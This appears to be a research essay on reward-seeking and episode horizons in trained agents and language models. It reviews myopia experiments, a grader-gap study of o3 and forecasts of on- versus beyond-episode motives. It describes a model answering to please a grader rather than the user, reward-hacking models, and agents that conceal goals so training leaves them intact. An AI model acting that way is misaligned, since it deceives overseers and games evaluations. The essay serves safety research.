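Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a small game to find out which training methods make an agent give up reward now for more reward later, even when engineers have told the method to ignore later rewards. At each step the agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on its previous one:

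| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more now, whatever it did last time, but cooperating raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor of γ, the gain of 1 on the next step is worth γ now, so cooperating is better only if γ is above 0.5. In the experiment, γ is 0, which makes every step its own episode, so a training method that follows this setting should produce an agent that defects.

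A simple policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely the more reward followed it, passed the test because its agents almost always learned to defect.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the higher one, sometimes learned to cooperate even with γ at 0. If an agent usually repeats its previous action, most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −0.5. It can therefore estimate that cooperating is as good as defecting, although defecting always earns more at that moment. Krueger and colleagues found that 10 of 30 agents ended up cooperating most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in much longer runs. The researchers had started each agent with an invented memory of defecting and earning −0.5, and had set its previous action to cooperation. Without that unusual start, every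 agent learned to defect.

These Q-learning agents gave up reward at each step without any concern for the next one. A more sophisticated agent might do the same by reasoning. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes 10 points from it in the next. An agent that cares only about its current episode should press it, but it may refrain if it believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. It then expects 1 − 10 = −9 points if it presses, because its predecessor probably pressed too, and 0 if it refrains. An observer could easily mistake its refusal to press for concern about the next episode.

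### When training also selects between agents

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, the process replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then slightly changes settings such as how fast each one learns.

Suppose one learner cooperates 90% of the time and another 10%. The first averages a reward of −0.05 per step and the second −0.45, so the outer loop will tend to copy the first, even though the updates within each learner still favour defecting.

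With large populations and short intervals between its runs, the outer loop often led learners to cooperate. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it. Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop ran after every step, which a longer time horizon can't explain. The correlation between a learner's successive choices can explain it, because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step and so has a good score.

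Moving each learner to a different copy of the game after every step could remove most of the effect, because another learner then collected the benefit of its cooperation. Even then, learners in one setting with a small population cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In another experiment, a simulated news site recommended articles and was scored on how well it predicted what users would click. Such a system can improve its predictions by learning about its users or by making them easier to predict. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Moving the systems between groups of users didn't reduce the drift here.

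Developers run a kind of outer loop when they train several versions of a model and release the best one. Carlsmith thinks such loops may exert much weaker pressure than ordinary updates. Picking one version out of eight provides at most three bits of information, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights many thousands of times. The learners in Krueger and colleagues' game were also tiny, and in the policy-gradient version the policy was a single adjustable number. Their results identify methods that can favour later episodes, but we can't use these results to estimate how strongly those methods affect a language model.

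### Do recent language models pursue reward?

Unlike these small learners, a language model has read about how engineers train models and can reason about its own training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model late in its training. When a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones, the model answered 4.

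Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research wanted a measure that didn't depend on what a model writes about its reasons. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one coding style and the company's leadership prefers another. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use the style that the first copy's graders reward. If the first copy uses it in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points.

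They applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed fairly flat and close to zero. In another model, which separate researchers had trained to reward-hack, the gap on one coding style was 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

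This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks earns reward. It doesn't show how far ahead the model looks, because the researchers varied what the grader wanted and not when the reward would count. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the team, acknowledges that a model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to some later goal, and suggests that current models mostly want it for its own sake. It proposes distinguishing the two motives by changing what a model believes about the grader's power over the model's long-term goals.

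A similar experiment could measure the model's time horizon directly. One copy of the model could receive documents implying that a score affects only the current task, and another copy could receive documents implying that the score carries over to later tasks. If both copies gave up the same amount of immediate reward for a better score later, the model would probably not care about the score beyond the current task.

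### Does reward have to become a goal?

In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever produced the action that earned it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin, none of which involves thinking about reward. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to maximise reward, but since 2022 some researchers have objected that this describes the training process and needn't describe what the trained agent wants.

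Supporters of this view often use humans as an example. When someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as remembering that the restaurant was nearby. This makes the person more likely to go again, but usually doesn't make them care about the reward signal itself. Many people would turn down a drug that flooded their brains with reward if it would make them stop caring about their friends, because they judge the offer by what they care about now. Supporters also often cite evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making that their main aim.

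These examples show that reward need not become a goal, but some people do pursue pleasure for its own sake, which is evidence that it sometimes does. The argument is weaker for language models in one respect. People learn to love friends and food long before they hear about the brain's reward system, whereas a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning starts. The model may therefore already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen, and the growing grader gap suggests that something like this can happen.

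If the objectors are right, the end of the episode might matter little to a trained agent. A robot that has learned to want rubbish in bins has no obvious reason to stop wanting it when the scoring stops. Brown and Young's maze agents still favoured features of their old goal after training on a new one, which is consistent with this view.

We can also ask which motives would earn the most reward and so survive training. Redwood Research describes one such account, the *behavioural selection model*, in which several kinds of motive fit the same training record equally well. A coding agent that scores perfectly in training might want high scores. It might instead want the shop to prosper for decades, and seek high scores so that training leaves that goal in place. Or it might have several narrower tendencies, such as tidying code and making error messages disappear, that together earn a perfect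 score.

Since all of these agents earn the same reward, which one training produces must depend on other factors. Redwood Research suggests that a single simple goal has an advantage because it applies in every task. An agent with a distant goal also has to work out that high scores serve that goal. If this extra step never changes what the agent does in training, it may gradually disappear and leave an agent that just wants high scores. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how quickly an unused step would disappear.

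An agent that wants reward might care about the total for the whole episode, or only about the return that follows its current action. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the two are equal at every step, so training can't separate them. They differ when rewards arrive along the way. Suppose an agent has already earned 0.4 and can still earn 0.6. If it cares only about the return that follows its current action, it has no reason to protect the 0.4.

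### This episode or every episode?

An *on-episode* reward-seeker wants reward only in its current episode, while a *beyond-episode* reward-seeker also wants it in other episodes, such as those of every copy that shares its weights. Which kind an agent is depends partly on what it treats as itself. Pre-training text usually refers to an AI system by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers often then train the model to have a consistent character. A model may therefore start reinforcement learning with a broad idea of whose reward counts.

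Training discourages an agent from caring about reward in other episodes only if episodes affect one another. Suppose two copies of an agent work on different parts of a program, and each earns a score for its own part. One copy takes time to help the other, which lowers its own score from 1 to 0.9 and raises the other's from 0.5 to 1. The total goes up by 0.4, but training makes the helper's actions less likely. If episodes never interact, as in most current training, the helper's broader concern doesn't lower its score and can survive. Joint projects are likely to become more common in training, which would increase the pressure on agents to seek reward only within their own episode. This would also be a small change for the network, because the agent would still want the same thing, only over a shorter period.

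A 2026 forecast that covers only models that seek reward for its own sake gives a 55% chance that they will be on-episode reward-seekers, which care only about reward within the current episode. It gives a 20% chance that they will have a beyond-episode interest and act on it during training, and a 25% chance that they will avoid acting on it so that training doesn't remove it. These figures are judgements, and a small change in how episodes interact could shift them considerably.

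### What do the human findings add?

Most of what we might learn from research on people is already consistent with the selection argument, under which an agent could have any motive that earns enough reward. The human findings are useful only if they help us judge which motive is more likely when several would earn the same reward in training.

Suppose the coding agent earned extra reward for its notes during training and still writes them after release. It may seem to care about the agent that takes over tomorrow, but it could be writing from habit. Researchers could test this by telling it that the shop will delete the software tonight, so nobody will read the note. An agent that writes notes to help its successor should stop, while one that writes them from habit should continue. The selection argument alone doesn't predict which will happen, because both agents earned the same reward.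 Research on habit suggests that the useless notes should become more common with longer training and appear mainly in familiar situations.

Liu and colleagues found that language agents repeated outdated actions more often as training went on, which gives this some support. The evidence from people is weaker, since longer practice in the laboratory has often failed to make them continue an action after its outcome has lost its value.

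Human craving suggests that an agent could come to value a stand-in for what its designers wanted. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. When an agent works on a shop's payment code, for example, passing tests is a means to working payments. An agent that valued passing tests for its own sake might keep fixing failed tests after handing in its work, even if it didn't care about the shop's future.

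But this also follows from the selection argument, because training that rewards working software also rewards whatever reliably goes with it. A more specific prediction from craving is that a cue such as a red "failed" label would temporarily pull the agent towards the tests more strongly than their learned value justifies. Nobody has yet shown this effect in a trained agent, so the human research suggests a test to run but doesn't give us a reason to expect craving.

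Research on discounting suggests that an agent may have several horizons at once. Suppose half of an agent's training tasks lasted ten minutes, 30% lasted an hour and 20% lasted a day, and it now faces an unfamiliar task with no obvious end. If it weighs each outcome by the chance that the episode will still be running, an outcome five minutes away gets full weight, one half an hour away gets 0.5, and one three hours away gets 0.2. Its concern for the future would fall gradually instead of stopping at a single boundary.

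The selection argument doesn't by itself predict this gradual decline, but we could derive it from the lengths of the training tasks without studying people. Like Sozou's model of unknown risk, the mixture of task lengths doesn't predict preference reversals, because the agent gives later outcomes more weight the longer the task lasts. The mixture also gives no weight to anything more than a day away, so an agent that cared about next year would have to get that concern from somewhere else, such as its pre-training text.

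Discounting can also be hard to separate from the question of who benefits. The Long Now Foundation describes an experiment in which people were least willing to invest in a common good when the benefit lay furthest in the future, and they were also least likely to share in it. With trained agents, researchers can vary the delay and the beneficiary independently. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point now to gain 3 points elsewhere:

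| What the agent wants | 3 points in its own episode, in three hours | 3 points for another copy, immediately | 3 points for another copy, tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in this episode, without discounting | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Reward for all copies, without discounting | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Reward for all copies, with steep discounting | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |

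An experiment that offered only the last choice couldn't distinguish an agent that doesn't count other copies as itself from one that does but is impatient. Engineers would need to know which they had, because longer episodes might make the impatient agent more patient but wouldn't by themselves make the first agent care about its copies.
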